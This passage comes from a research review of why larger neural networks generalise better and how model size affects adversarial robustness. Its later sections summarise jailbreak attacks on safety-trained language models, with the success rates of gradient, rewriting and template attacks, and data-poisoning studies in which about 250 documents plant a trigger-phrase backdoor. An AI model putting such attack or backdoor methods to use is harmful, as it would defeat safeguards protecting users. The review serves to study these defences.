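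The proof starts with one model fixed in advance, for which the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). We set this bound equal to the model's share of the total risk of failure, P(h) × δ, and solve for t, which gives the square-root term. The shares add up to no more than δ, so the guarantee holds for all the models at once, including whichever one training produces.

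A generalisation bound can favour simple models by giving each one a weight of about 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of its compressed file. If a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and compresses to 1 kilobyte, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 24% on new pictures, with 95% confidence. At about 18 kilobytes, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters and takes up 22 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it would have to shrink more than a thousandfold for the bound to fall below 100%.

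Such compression is possible. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Early guarantees of this kind relied on restricting the trained weights to a small subspace, so that a few numbers describe them all. One objection is that nobody uses such networks. Wilson replies that they often perform nearly as well as unrestricted ones, and that more recent guarantees for language models do not need the restriction.

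In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether real networks are biased towards simple functions. They used functions with seven on/off inputs and one on/off output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with the length of its description, fast enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions at longer description lengths.

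They then weakened this simplicity bias by starting from larger random weights, and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors. On the other 64 inputs, the networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, all the networks did badly. Because 2^64 functions fit the 64 training inputs, a learner with no preference among those functions did no better than chance.

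This is the best direct evidence that simplicity bias helps, since the experiment changed the bias while keeping the size and type of network the same. But because the size was fixed, the experiment cannot show that larger networks have a stronger bias. Wilson bases that claim partly on work by Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models tend to generate simpler sequences.

### What a bound can show about language models

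Finzi and colleagues adapt the argument to language models. The tokens of a text are not independent of one another, so they ask a narrower question than usual: what would the loss be if each next token were drawn afresh after the same preceding text? The loss on one token also has no upper limit, so they mix a little random guessing into the model's predictions. Their bound has four terms on top of the training loss:

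loss on redrawn tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. C measures complexity and is approximately the parameters per training token times the bits per parameter times ln 2. Σ is the loss variation, which measures how much the loss on individual tokens differs from what the model's own probabilities imply. The quantisation gap is the extra loss from rounding the weights to the chosen number of bits.

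The limit of about 1.8 in the previous section comes from a worked example with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and one parameter per 20 tokens, which makes C about 1/9. The losses are in nats, as before.

| Term | Calculation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss from random guessing, C ln V | 11 × 1/9 | 1.22 |
| Loss variation, Σ√C | 1/10 × 1/3 | 0.03 |
| Cost of mixing in random guesses, √(2C) | 1.4 × 1/3 | 0.47 |
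| Quantisation gap | assumed | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

With a training loss of 2, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 on redrawn tokens. Random guessing would give about 11. These losses mean that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14% on its training text and, according to the bound, at least 2% on redrawn tokens, compared with 0.002% for a random guess. This rules out the idea that the model has merely memorised its text, but the bound is far too loose to detect the gain from doubling a model's size.

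The bound also does not directly show that larger models have smaller gaps. If tokens per parameter and bits per parameter stay the same, C and the two largest terms do too, and only the smaller terms shrink. In tests on the Pythia models, the loss variation fell with size but levelled off towards 0.27. The worked example assumes 0.1, but using 0.27 would add only about 0.06 to the total. The main terms can shrink only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

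Finzi and colleagues give an information-theoretic reason to expect this. If a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who has an identical untrained model, and both train their copies on each token once it has arrived, the two models stay identical. The number of bits needed to send a token depends on the probability that the current model gives it, so early tokens need many bits and later ones need fewer as the model improves. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the same text using the finished model, is an upper estimate of the information that training put into the weights. Because learning slows down, each additional token contributes less.

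For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters when the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. Doubling both the parameters and the text would therefore raise the total information by about 41% and lower the bits per parameter by about 29%.

The evidence is less direct than those percentages suggest. The estimate is an upper limit, and for every Pythia model it was higher than a count of 4 bits per parameter. It would fall below that count only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, well beyond the largest Pythia model. Tests of practical rounding methods support the same conclusion, since other researchers have found that larger models lose less performance when rounded to a given number of bits. But Finzi and colleagues found only a slight effect with GPTQ, and they left out the largest Pythia model because it failed to quantise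 properly.

Wilson makes the stronger claim that a larger trained model can take less memory in total than a smaller one. The Pythia results do not support this, since total information rises with size. Both could be true, because the Pythia comparison gives larger models more text to learn from, while Wilson's argument makes most sense for a fixed training set.

### Flat solutions take up more room

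If we change a trained network's weights slightly and the training loss hardly rises, the network is at a flat minimum. If the loss rises steeply, the minimum is sharp. Most minima are flat in some directions and sharp in others. Effective dimensionality counts the sharp directions:

N_eff = Σ λ/(λ + α)

Each λ is the curvature of the loss in one direction, and α sets how much curvature counts as sharp. With curvatures of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01 and α = 1, the four terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.09 and 0.01, so a four-parameter model has an effective dimensionality of 2. Weights in flat directions do not need precise values, so they can be stored in fewer bits, which connects flatness to the compression argument.

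Maddox and colleagues, whose results Wilson reproduces, measured effective dimensionality in versions of ResNet18 with increasingly wide layers. Effective dimensionality rose until the networks could just fit the training data, then fell along with the test loss as the networks grew further.

If the region of weights around a flat minimum is twice as wide in every direction as the region around a sharp one, it has about a thousand times the volume with 10 parameters and about 10^30 times the volume with 100. Real minima are not uniformly wide, but any advantage in width still multiplies with each added direction. This suggests that, with many parameters, training would probably end in a flat region because flat regions fill most of the available space.

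If this is right, good generalisation should not depend on any special property of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. Wilson cites two tests of this. Geiping and colleagues removed the randomness by training large image networks with steps calculated from the whole training set, and accuracy was nearly as good. Chiang and colleagues used no gradients and instead drew weights at random until a set fitted the training data. The results were competitive with ordinary training, but the method is feasible only for small problems, since the chance of drawing weights that fit the data falls sharply as examples are added. Mingard and colleagues also found that ordinary training and random sampling lead to similar functions on their seven-input problem.

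In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against the strongest version of this argument. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights of different scales. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate (small steps) and batches of 128 images, every version classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Continuing for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the difference. With a standard, well-tuned method that used larger steps and a penalty on large weights, the difference disappeared and accuracy was 94.2%.

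Wilson argues that an optimiser would have to be "actively adversarial" to find bad solutions if good ones fill most of the space. Yet the low-rate training, which was not adversarial, reached bad solutions just by starting from large weights. In defence of Wilson's argument, large starting weights probably put the network in a different part of the space, where flat regions are rarer. But then the volume of good solutions depends on which weights we count as typical, and the training method helps determine where the network ends up.

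Flatness can also differ between networks that compute the same function. In a network that uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output, but the curvature changes considerably. Wilson accepts that this makes it easy to construct flat solutions that generalise no better than sharp ones, but still sees flatness as a useful guide to the solutions that training finds.

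### Does calling a solution simple explain anything?

In each account so far, training favours a certain kind of solution, whether one with small weights, a short description or a flat surrounding region. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that researchers call each of these "simple" and then treat it as obvious that simple solutions generalise.

Classical theory calls a class of functions simple if it has low capacity. A theorem guarantees that if the capacity is finite, every function in the class will have a training error close to its true error once there are enough examples, whatever the source of the data. This guarantee applies even to a small class made up entirely of complicated functions. The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of capacity, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no comparable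 theorem about the simplicity of an individual function, and they doubt there could be one, because a function that is short to describe in one language can be long in another.

The forum post *Inductive biases stick around* argues that, among networks with zero training error, the larger ones must be simpler because they generalise better and training roughly favours simplicity. This argument uses good generalisation as evidence of simplicity, so it cannot also use simplicity to explain good generalisation. A commenter on the post adds that "simple" sometimes means smooth and sometimes means short to describe, and that a function can be one without the other. For example, a penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, and quantisation does the reverse.

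Wilson replies, with good reason, that the countable-hypothesis bound is a theorem about individual models and doesn't assume that the world is simple. Anyone can measure a model's training error and the length of its compressed file, put both into the formula and obtain a guarantee. The bound also distinguishes the two cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because a network that has memorised random labels cannot have both a short file and a low training error. Changing the description language adds at most the length of a translation program to the file. Wilson puts this at a few kilobytes and considers it negligible beside datasets that can run to terabytes.

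That last point holds for language models but not for CIFAR-10. By the calculation above, the bound becomes useless for 50,000 pictures once the file exceeds about 18 kilobytes, and a single kilobyte raises the limit from almost nothing to 24%. A few kilobytes of translation could therefore weaken the guarantee considerably.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue in a footnote that these bounds are tight only when models that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is itself an assumption about the data. This seems too strong as an objection to the guarantee, since compressibility can be checked after training, just like training error in the classical theory, which doesn't promise that training error will be low either. The objection is more convincing when applied to the explanation. The bound holds because there are at most 2^k different files of k bits, so few models can have short files.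 It would hold equally well if we had reserved the short files for a list of very complicated models. The bound therefore doesn't explain why networks trained on real pictures and text turn out to be compressible in ordinary file formats.

Part of the answer must lie in the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possibilities, including that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. They also cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding. On this view, a preference for simplicity is useful for some tasks and not for others. Mingard and colleagues' results on very complex targets agree with this. Teney and colleagues likewise found that the simplicity bias of common networks suits image classification but not data in tables.

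### Lucky subnetworks

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed a different kind of explanation in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). A large network contains many smaller ones, which we can obtain by deleting some of its weights. A few of these start with random weights that suit the task, and a larger network has more chances to contain one. There are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 20 weights from 100, and about three million times as many ways to choose 20 from 200.

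Frankle and Carbin looked for such winning tickets by training a network, deleting the smallest weights, resetting the remaining ones to their original starting values and training again. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they found subnetworks with less than 10 to 20% of the weights that matched the accuracy of the full network without taking longer to train. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy when given new random starting values, so the starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections.

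This control experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but its result has not held up everywhere. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), by Zhuang Liu and colleagues, found that the original starting values gave no advantage over new random ones when training used a larger learning rate. In later work on larger image networks, resetting the weights to their starting values no longer worked, so Frankle and colleagues had to reset them to their values from slightly later in training, when the full network had already done some of the learning.

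Finding a ticket also does not show that it explains why the large network works. Frankle and Carbin could identify the winning weights only after training the full network, so the choice of weights already depended on the training data. The full network may not have been relying on that subnetwork alone. The hypothesis is also mainly about why large networks are easier to train. It does not explain why a lucky starting point should lead to a function that works on new data rather than one that only fits the training data.

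### More room for features

For language models, we mainly need to explain why a larger model fits text better. One proposal is based on how networks represent features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence is a question". A network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with 1,000 values allows only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but text has many more features than that. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes little error when most features are absent most of the time. When two overlapping features occur together, each interferes with the network's reading of the other.

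More dimensions reduce the interference. The average squared overlap between two random directions in a space of m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling the dimensions halves it. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore built a theory of scaling on this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They varied the amount of superposition in a small model. With little superposition, the model represented only the most common features, and how fast its loss fell as it grew depended on how common the remaining features were. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. They report that several families of open language models have strong superposition and losses that follow approximately the same rule.

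The rule is also consistent with the Chinchilla scaling law if depth grows in proportion to width. The number of parameters then grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/m falls as N^−0.33, close to Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent of 0.35. If only the width grows, the number of parameters grows as its square and the loss should fall as N^−0.5, so the match depends on how developers shape their models. The match is also weak evidence because other theories can produce similar curves. The theory does not address the generalisation gap, because the small model is given its features from the start, whereas a language model must discover them in a limited amount of text.

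### Setting the explanations against each other

Language models and image classifiers test different explanations. A language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter never fits its training data perfectly, so benign overfitting in Bartlett and colleagues' sense is not the reason that larger language models predict better. Simplicity may help to explain why their generalisation gap is very small, but shrinking that gap further would improve their predictions little. Superposition is a better candidate because it predicts that larger models will have a lower loss on both training text and new text.

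Superposition might explain how a classifier became able to fit every training picture, but not which of the many perfect fits training will choose. A preference for simple solutions might explain that choice. Maddox and colleagues varied network size and found that larger networks reached flatter solutions. Mingard and colleagues varied the preference for simplicity and found that it improved accuracy on simple targets. Neither experiment shows that extra parameters improve predictions by leading to simpler solutions, and Mingard and colleagues used a very small problem.

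Das and colleagues show that a network can fit its training data and still generalise badly if the training method is poor. The most defensible view for image classifiers is that extra parameters make good solutions easier to reach, while the data and the training method determine how much of that benefit appears. The explanations also differ on whether a finished network still needs all its parameters. The lottery-ticket and simplicity explanations suggest that many are dispensable, while superposition suggests that a narrower network would have more interference.

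## Are larger networks harder to fool?

Larger networks are often harder to fool than smaller ones, but the advantage is reliable only when they are also trained to resist attack. Without that training, the advantage depends on the task, the network's design and the kind of attack, and it sometimes disappears. The evidence is better for image classifiers than for language models. Most controlled experiments on language models use simple classification tasks, such as detecting spam.

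The standard attack on an image classifier uses much the same calculation as training, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it. A common budget lets the attack change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A one-step attack makes the whole permitted change at once. An iterative attack is much stronger because it takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one.

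### Widening a single classifier

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested the effect of size on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They built versions with between half and twice the usual number of channels in every layer. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the number of channels, so the widest version had about 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest. They trained each version once normally and once with adversarial training. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a network didn't score higher just for being better at ordinary classification.

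Without adversarial training, networks of intermediate width were the most robust. With adversarial training, robustness to one-step attacks kept rising with width, and the double-width network was almost as accurate on images altered by these attacks as on clean ones. Wider networks also usually resisted iterative attacks better after adversarial training, but under these attacks none came close to its accuracy on clean images.

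The steady gains therefore apply to a weak attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained only on one-step examples, which gave almost no protection against stronger, iterative attacks. For the standard-width network with a maximum change of 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy under the strongest iterative attack rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

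Making the network deeper also helped a little, both with and without adversarial training. With two extra blocks of layers and a maximum change of 8, one-step accuracy rose from 27.2% to 30.0% for the ordinary network and from 74.5% to 75.6% for the adversarially trained one. Extra depth changes more of the design than extra width does, so the width experiment isolates the effect of size better. But the depth result is a reason not to treat the peak in width as a general law.

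### When the attack is what fails

A network can look robust because the attack on it was badly made. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested Inception v3 with a one-step attack that uses the true label, its accuracy was 88.7% on attacked images and 76.6% on clean ones. The attack left a pattern that depended on the correct label, and the network had apparently learned to recognise it. They avoided this in their experiment on network size by using a different attack.

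Iterative attacks can fail too, for example when the steps are the wrong size or the gradient used to choose their direction is uninformative. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that such failures explained why earlier studies disagreed about the effect of network size. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST digits and a third, a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths and without adversarial training. They attacked all of them with a standard iterative method and checked for six known signs of a failed attack. They then repeated the test with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one based on random search, which doesn't use gradients.

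The diagnostic tool found no sign of failure, and the larger networks made clearly fewer errors under attack in all three cases. On these small problems, size helped without adversarial training, which counts against the claim that it helps only with such training.

Gupta and colleagues' study does not show that the benefit of size is reliable, however. They attacked only 1,000 test images per collection, and both collections are much simpler than ImageNet. They also counted all errors on attacked images, including those the network would have made without an attack, which gives networks with better ordinary accuracy an advantage. Kurakin and colleagues' ratio removes that advantage. The difference in measures probably explains only part of the disagreement, because Gupta and colleagues found that robustness kept improving with size even where ordinary accuracy had stopped improving.

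They also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant in two ways. The upper bound they calculated from the weights was too loose to be useful. The lower bound, which they obtained by measuring how sharply the output changed near test images, tended to be smaller for the networks that resisted attack better, at least for two of the three kinds. This fits the idea that extra parameters let a network be smoother, which is the subject of the theorem in the next section.

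### Size within a family and across families

Parameter counts are much less informative about robustness when comparing published models of different designs, as most people choosing a classifier do. In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) attacked ready-trained networks from several families, including ResNet, ShuffleNet and YOLO, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Like Kurakin and colleagues, they measured robustness by dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy beforehand. Larger networks tended to be more robust than smaller ones in the same family, though not in every family and sometimes only marginally. Across families, there was little correlation between size and robustness.

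Effective dimensionality, the number of sharp directions in the loss described in the previous section, was a better guide to robustness. Networks with fewer sharp directions generally kept more of their accuracy under attack. Larger networks usually had fewer, which suggests one way size might help, but adversarial training also reduced the number. In one set of experiments on networks of fixed size, each 10-point drop in effective dimensionality was associated with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of accuracy kept under attack.

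Khachaturov and Mullins caution that this is a correlation. ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets did not follow the usual relationship between size and effective dimensionality. Still, the result suggests why size could be an unreliable guide to robustness. If robustness depends on the kind of solution training reaches, a small network with a suitable training method can be more robust than a large one without it.

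### A formula for released models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, put a number on the benefit of size. They tested 36 released image models and fitted this formula to the results:

ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(parameters)

ASR is the attack success rate in per cent. For a network with 25 million parameters, about the size of ResNet50, the logarithm is 7.40 and the formula gives 42.1%. For one with 1.1 billion, the logarithm is 9.04 and the formula gives 20.1%. Each doubling of size lowers the attack success rate by about 4 percentage points. The formula cannot hold beyond about 35 billion parameters, where it would give a negative rate.

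Zimmerli and colleagues use the word "attack" more broadly than the other image studies do. They averaged over random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, objects moved onto new backgrounds, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic renditions such as paintings and sketches. None of these searches for the change that would most harm a particular network. In this report's terms, most of them measure robustness to corruption and distribution shift. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so the formula is not evidence about robustness to a determined attacker.

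It doesn't isolate the effect of size either. The 36 models differ in design, training method and data, and the larger ones tend to have learned from more pictures (the correlation is 0.59). A second formula, which includes the amount of training data, lowers the estimated effect of size only slightly, to 12.53 points per tenfold increase, and estimates just 0.46 points for a tenfold increase in data. But neither formula accounts for the quality of the data or the training method, and these can matter a great deal.

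Four CLIP models in the study share one design and have 428 million parameters each, but learned from different collections of pictures. Their average attack success rates ranged from 18.5% to 27.1%. By the formula, that 8.6-point gap corresponds to a more than fourfold difference in size.

Training on the right kind of altered picture had an even larger effect. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, an ordinary ResNet50 got only 26% of pictures right under the heaviest mask, while people scored above 93% at every level of masking. Further training in which half the pictures carried a similar but fainter mask raised the network's score to 87% without changing its number of parameters. The protection extended to masks with different shapes and sizes but largely failed when the masks had unfamiliar colours.

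### How far scale can go with adversarial training

The most thorough study of size in adversarially trained classifiers is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which applies the methods behind the Chinchilla scaling law to CIFAR-10. The researchers trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8. They ran a ten-step attack on each training picture before the network learned from it, so each training step took about nine times as much computation as usual.

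CIFAR-10's own training pictures are far too few for this purpose, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more. Some generators produced better pictures than others, and the scaling law takes account of this:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The formula has the same form as the Chinchilla law, except that D counts training images, L combines the loss on clean and attacked images, and B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated images. Poor generated images raise the loss that remains however large the network becomes, and change how much adding more images reduces the loss.

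With good pictures, extra computation is best used to increase the network and the data at about the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the number of pictures about 3.3 times as large. The previous record holder on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, did not follow this rule. It had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more data, and it scored 71.59%.

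Greater size therefore helps adversarially trained networks only if the training data grow too. The scaling law also implies that a network half the best size for a given amount of training computation can reach the same loss with about 10% more computation. This is useful for putting robust models on small devices, because a smaller network needs less memory and computation every time it runs.

Their largest run reached 73.71% accuracy on attacked pictures and 93.68% on clean ones, which was a record at the time. Later in 2024, *MeanSparse*, by Amini and colleagues, raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 75.28% by changing how the same trained network handles its internal values. This required no larger network, whereas further gains from scale would take much more computation.

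The scaling law predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre chips.

To find out why there is a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. Many no longer showed what their labels said. Some were unrecognisable, and in others the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid.

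If people correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average score on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. Much of the apparent ceiling may therefore come from invalid pictures in the test, though people still score about 17 points higher than the network.

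The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all from the research team. The attack targeted the network's weaknesses, so one designed to fool people might have lowered their score further. The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could also be partly luck, since the prediction extends far beyond any network the team trained.

The trend seen on CIFAR-10 also appears on ImageNet. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues in which larger adversarially trained networks generally did better under AutoAttack on that dataset. For images, then, adversarial training makes the benefit of size much more consistent, but it does not make it large, at least once the networks are already big.

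### Language models without safety training

Attacks on language models usually add or rewrite text, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount the way they can change a pixel. Early evidence about the effect of model size was limited. In an often-cited study, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were somewhat harder for people to manipulate, but they compared only three sizes.

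Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered a much wider range of sizes, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. For most experiments, they turned the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer and training on 20,000 labelled examples. The tasks included spotting spam, telling whether an IMDB film review was positive, judging which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful, and deciding which of two words was longer (WordLength).

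Classification makes the comparison fairer because even the smallest model could do most of the tasks and each answer is clearly right or wrong. Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which excludes mistakes a model makes without an attack. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text, chosen at random or by searching for one that would change the answer.

The results depended heavily on the task. On IMDB reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack worked better against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference.

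The results for Qwen2.5 were just as mixed. Larger models were more robust on IMDB and on judging harm, but not on spam. The differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data also reduced the differences, since larger models had written much of the text the Qwen2.5 models learned from.

The IMDB result suggests that size is an excellent defence, but the spam result suggests the opposite. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of emails correctly, and the largest 99%.

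The effect of size is more consistent when measured by the computation an attacker needs. Each attempt requires running the model, and larger models take more computation to run, so attacking them always takes more computation in absolute terms. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues divided the computation used in the attack by the computation used to train the model. This ratio was still usually higher for larger models. Larger Pythia models also took more attempts to fool than smaller ones, but the newer Qwen2.5 models took similar numbers of attempts at every size.

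### Models trained to refuse

Howe and colleagues also tested whether an attack could make the released chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training, answer harmful requests. Here, each larger model was more robust than the one before. The researchers think safety training is the reason, because in their other experiments larger models learned more from each example of an attack.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. The chat experiment differed from the others in task as well as training, and it included no version without safety training. The smallest chat model also refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest. Testing only the requests that a model had refused excludes these initial failures, but because the smallest model refused so unreliably, it may have been close to answering many of the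 rest.

The adversarial training experiments are better evidence because they apply the same procedure to models of different sizes. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With further rounds, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes.

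Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round takes more for a larger model. For example, if a model ten times as large needed half as many rounds, it would learn from half as many examples but use about five times as much computation. Which model is easier to protect therefore depends on whether attacked examples or computing power is in shorter supply.

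Adversarial training improved models of all sizes roughly in proportion. Models that started with an advantage kept it, but the gap between large and small models did not widen. The training makes the benefit of size more consistent, but on these tasks it also makes small models robust to the attack used in training.

Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained the Pythia models to resist text added at the end of an email, then tested them with text inserted 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the added text came at the start instead, no size of model was reliably protected, although the researchers only had the resources to run that test once.

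The choice of training attack matters too. Training against the strong, gradient-guided attack protected models of every size against a weaker one. Training on the weaker attack's random text gave much less protection against the strong attack, lowering its success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and helping large models less. A large model thus needs challenging examples to benefit from its extra capacity.

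### Attack spending against defence spending

An attacker can use more compute to search for longer, and a developer can use more to train against more attacks. Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep fooling the spam classifier 2% of the time as the developer puts more into adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against training compute on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker must double their compute whenever the developer doubles theirs.

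All the slopes were below 1, so the attacker had the advantage at every model size tested. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Larger models shifted the whole curve in the developer's favour, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. If that continued, defence would eventually take less compute than attack.

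This is an extrapolation from one kind of defence on simple tasks, and Howe and colleagues present it as conditional. The slopes were worse for the developer for a new kind of attack. However, a developer pays for training once, whereas an attacker who tailors the added text to each email pays every time. The slope alone is not enough to determine which side can more easily afford its costs.

### Cheap attacks on larger models

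Gradient-guided attacks require access to the weights and a lot of computation, so they may not be the attacks most models face. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack by how much computation they use. One searches for a string of tokens using gradients. Another has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third, which uses the least computation, puts the request into ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps against 200 kinds of harmful request, and another model judged whether the response was harmful.

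For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model, the table gives the average computation (in trillions of operations) needed for half the requests to succeed, followed by the attack success rate after ten steps.

| Model size | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
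| 7 billion | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |

Increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the compute needed for the gradient-guided attack by 20, but for the template attacks by only 2.8. After ten steps, the template attacks still worked on at least 94% of requests at every model size.

Even the factor of 20 overstates how much harder the larger model is to fool. It has 14 times as many parameters, and the gradient-guided attack runs the target model more than 100 times per step, so each step takes up to 14 times as much compute. Extra steps account for only the remaining factor of about 1.4. The compute needed for the other two attacks rises more slowly with the target model's size because they also run helper models whose size doesn't change.

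An attacker can also work out the text on a different model and reuse it, which avoids searching on the target. This succeeded on only 15% of requests against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but it shows that the computation needed to run a large model does not fully prevent attacks.

The same study also compares models of the same size that differ only in training. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of 8-billion-parameter models, released versions from several stages of training. The gradient-guided attack succeeded on every request against the version with no chat training. Its success rate fell to 31% after the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, then rose to 52% and 54% after two later stages. The success rate of templates also fell, from 100% to 50%, then rose to 67% and 90%.

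So later training can undo part of what earlier training achieved, without any change in size. Safety training doesn't always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training reduced the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75%, but increased that of the gradient-guided attack from 36% to 67%.

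These results support a narrower claim, that size helps most reliably against the kinds of attack covered in training or similar ones. We cannot tell which attacks those are from a general label such as "safety-trained".

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour. Larger models' ability to learn quickly from a few examples helps them in adversarial training, but it could also make them more vulnerable to poisoning.

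In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave further training to 23 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using data in which a small percentage of the examples were harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, but the trend did not hold in every family, and Gemma 2 was a notable exception. The models had already finished their main training, so the experiment is most relevant to companies that adapt a released model to their own data.

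Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a model's size made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed to attack it during the main training run. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents designed to make the models produce nonsense whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size.

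This was surprising because larger models normally learn from more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter model sees about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. If the share of poisoned text had mattered, the attacker would have needed more than 20 times as many documents. The number needed stayed nearly constant, so the extra clean text did not dilute the poison's effect.

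Neither study found that larger models were safer, and their results do not contradict each other. Bowen and colleagues compared models at the same percentage of poisoned examples, and larger ones learned more from them. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean text along with the size of the model, so any faster learning in the larger models came with much more clean data. Producing nonsense is a simple behaviour to teach, and subtler or more dangerous behaviour may need more poisoned documents.

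### Long prompts

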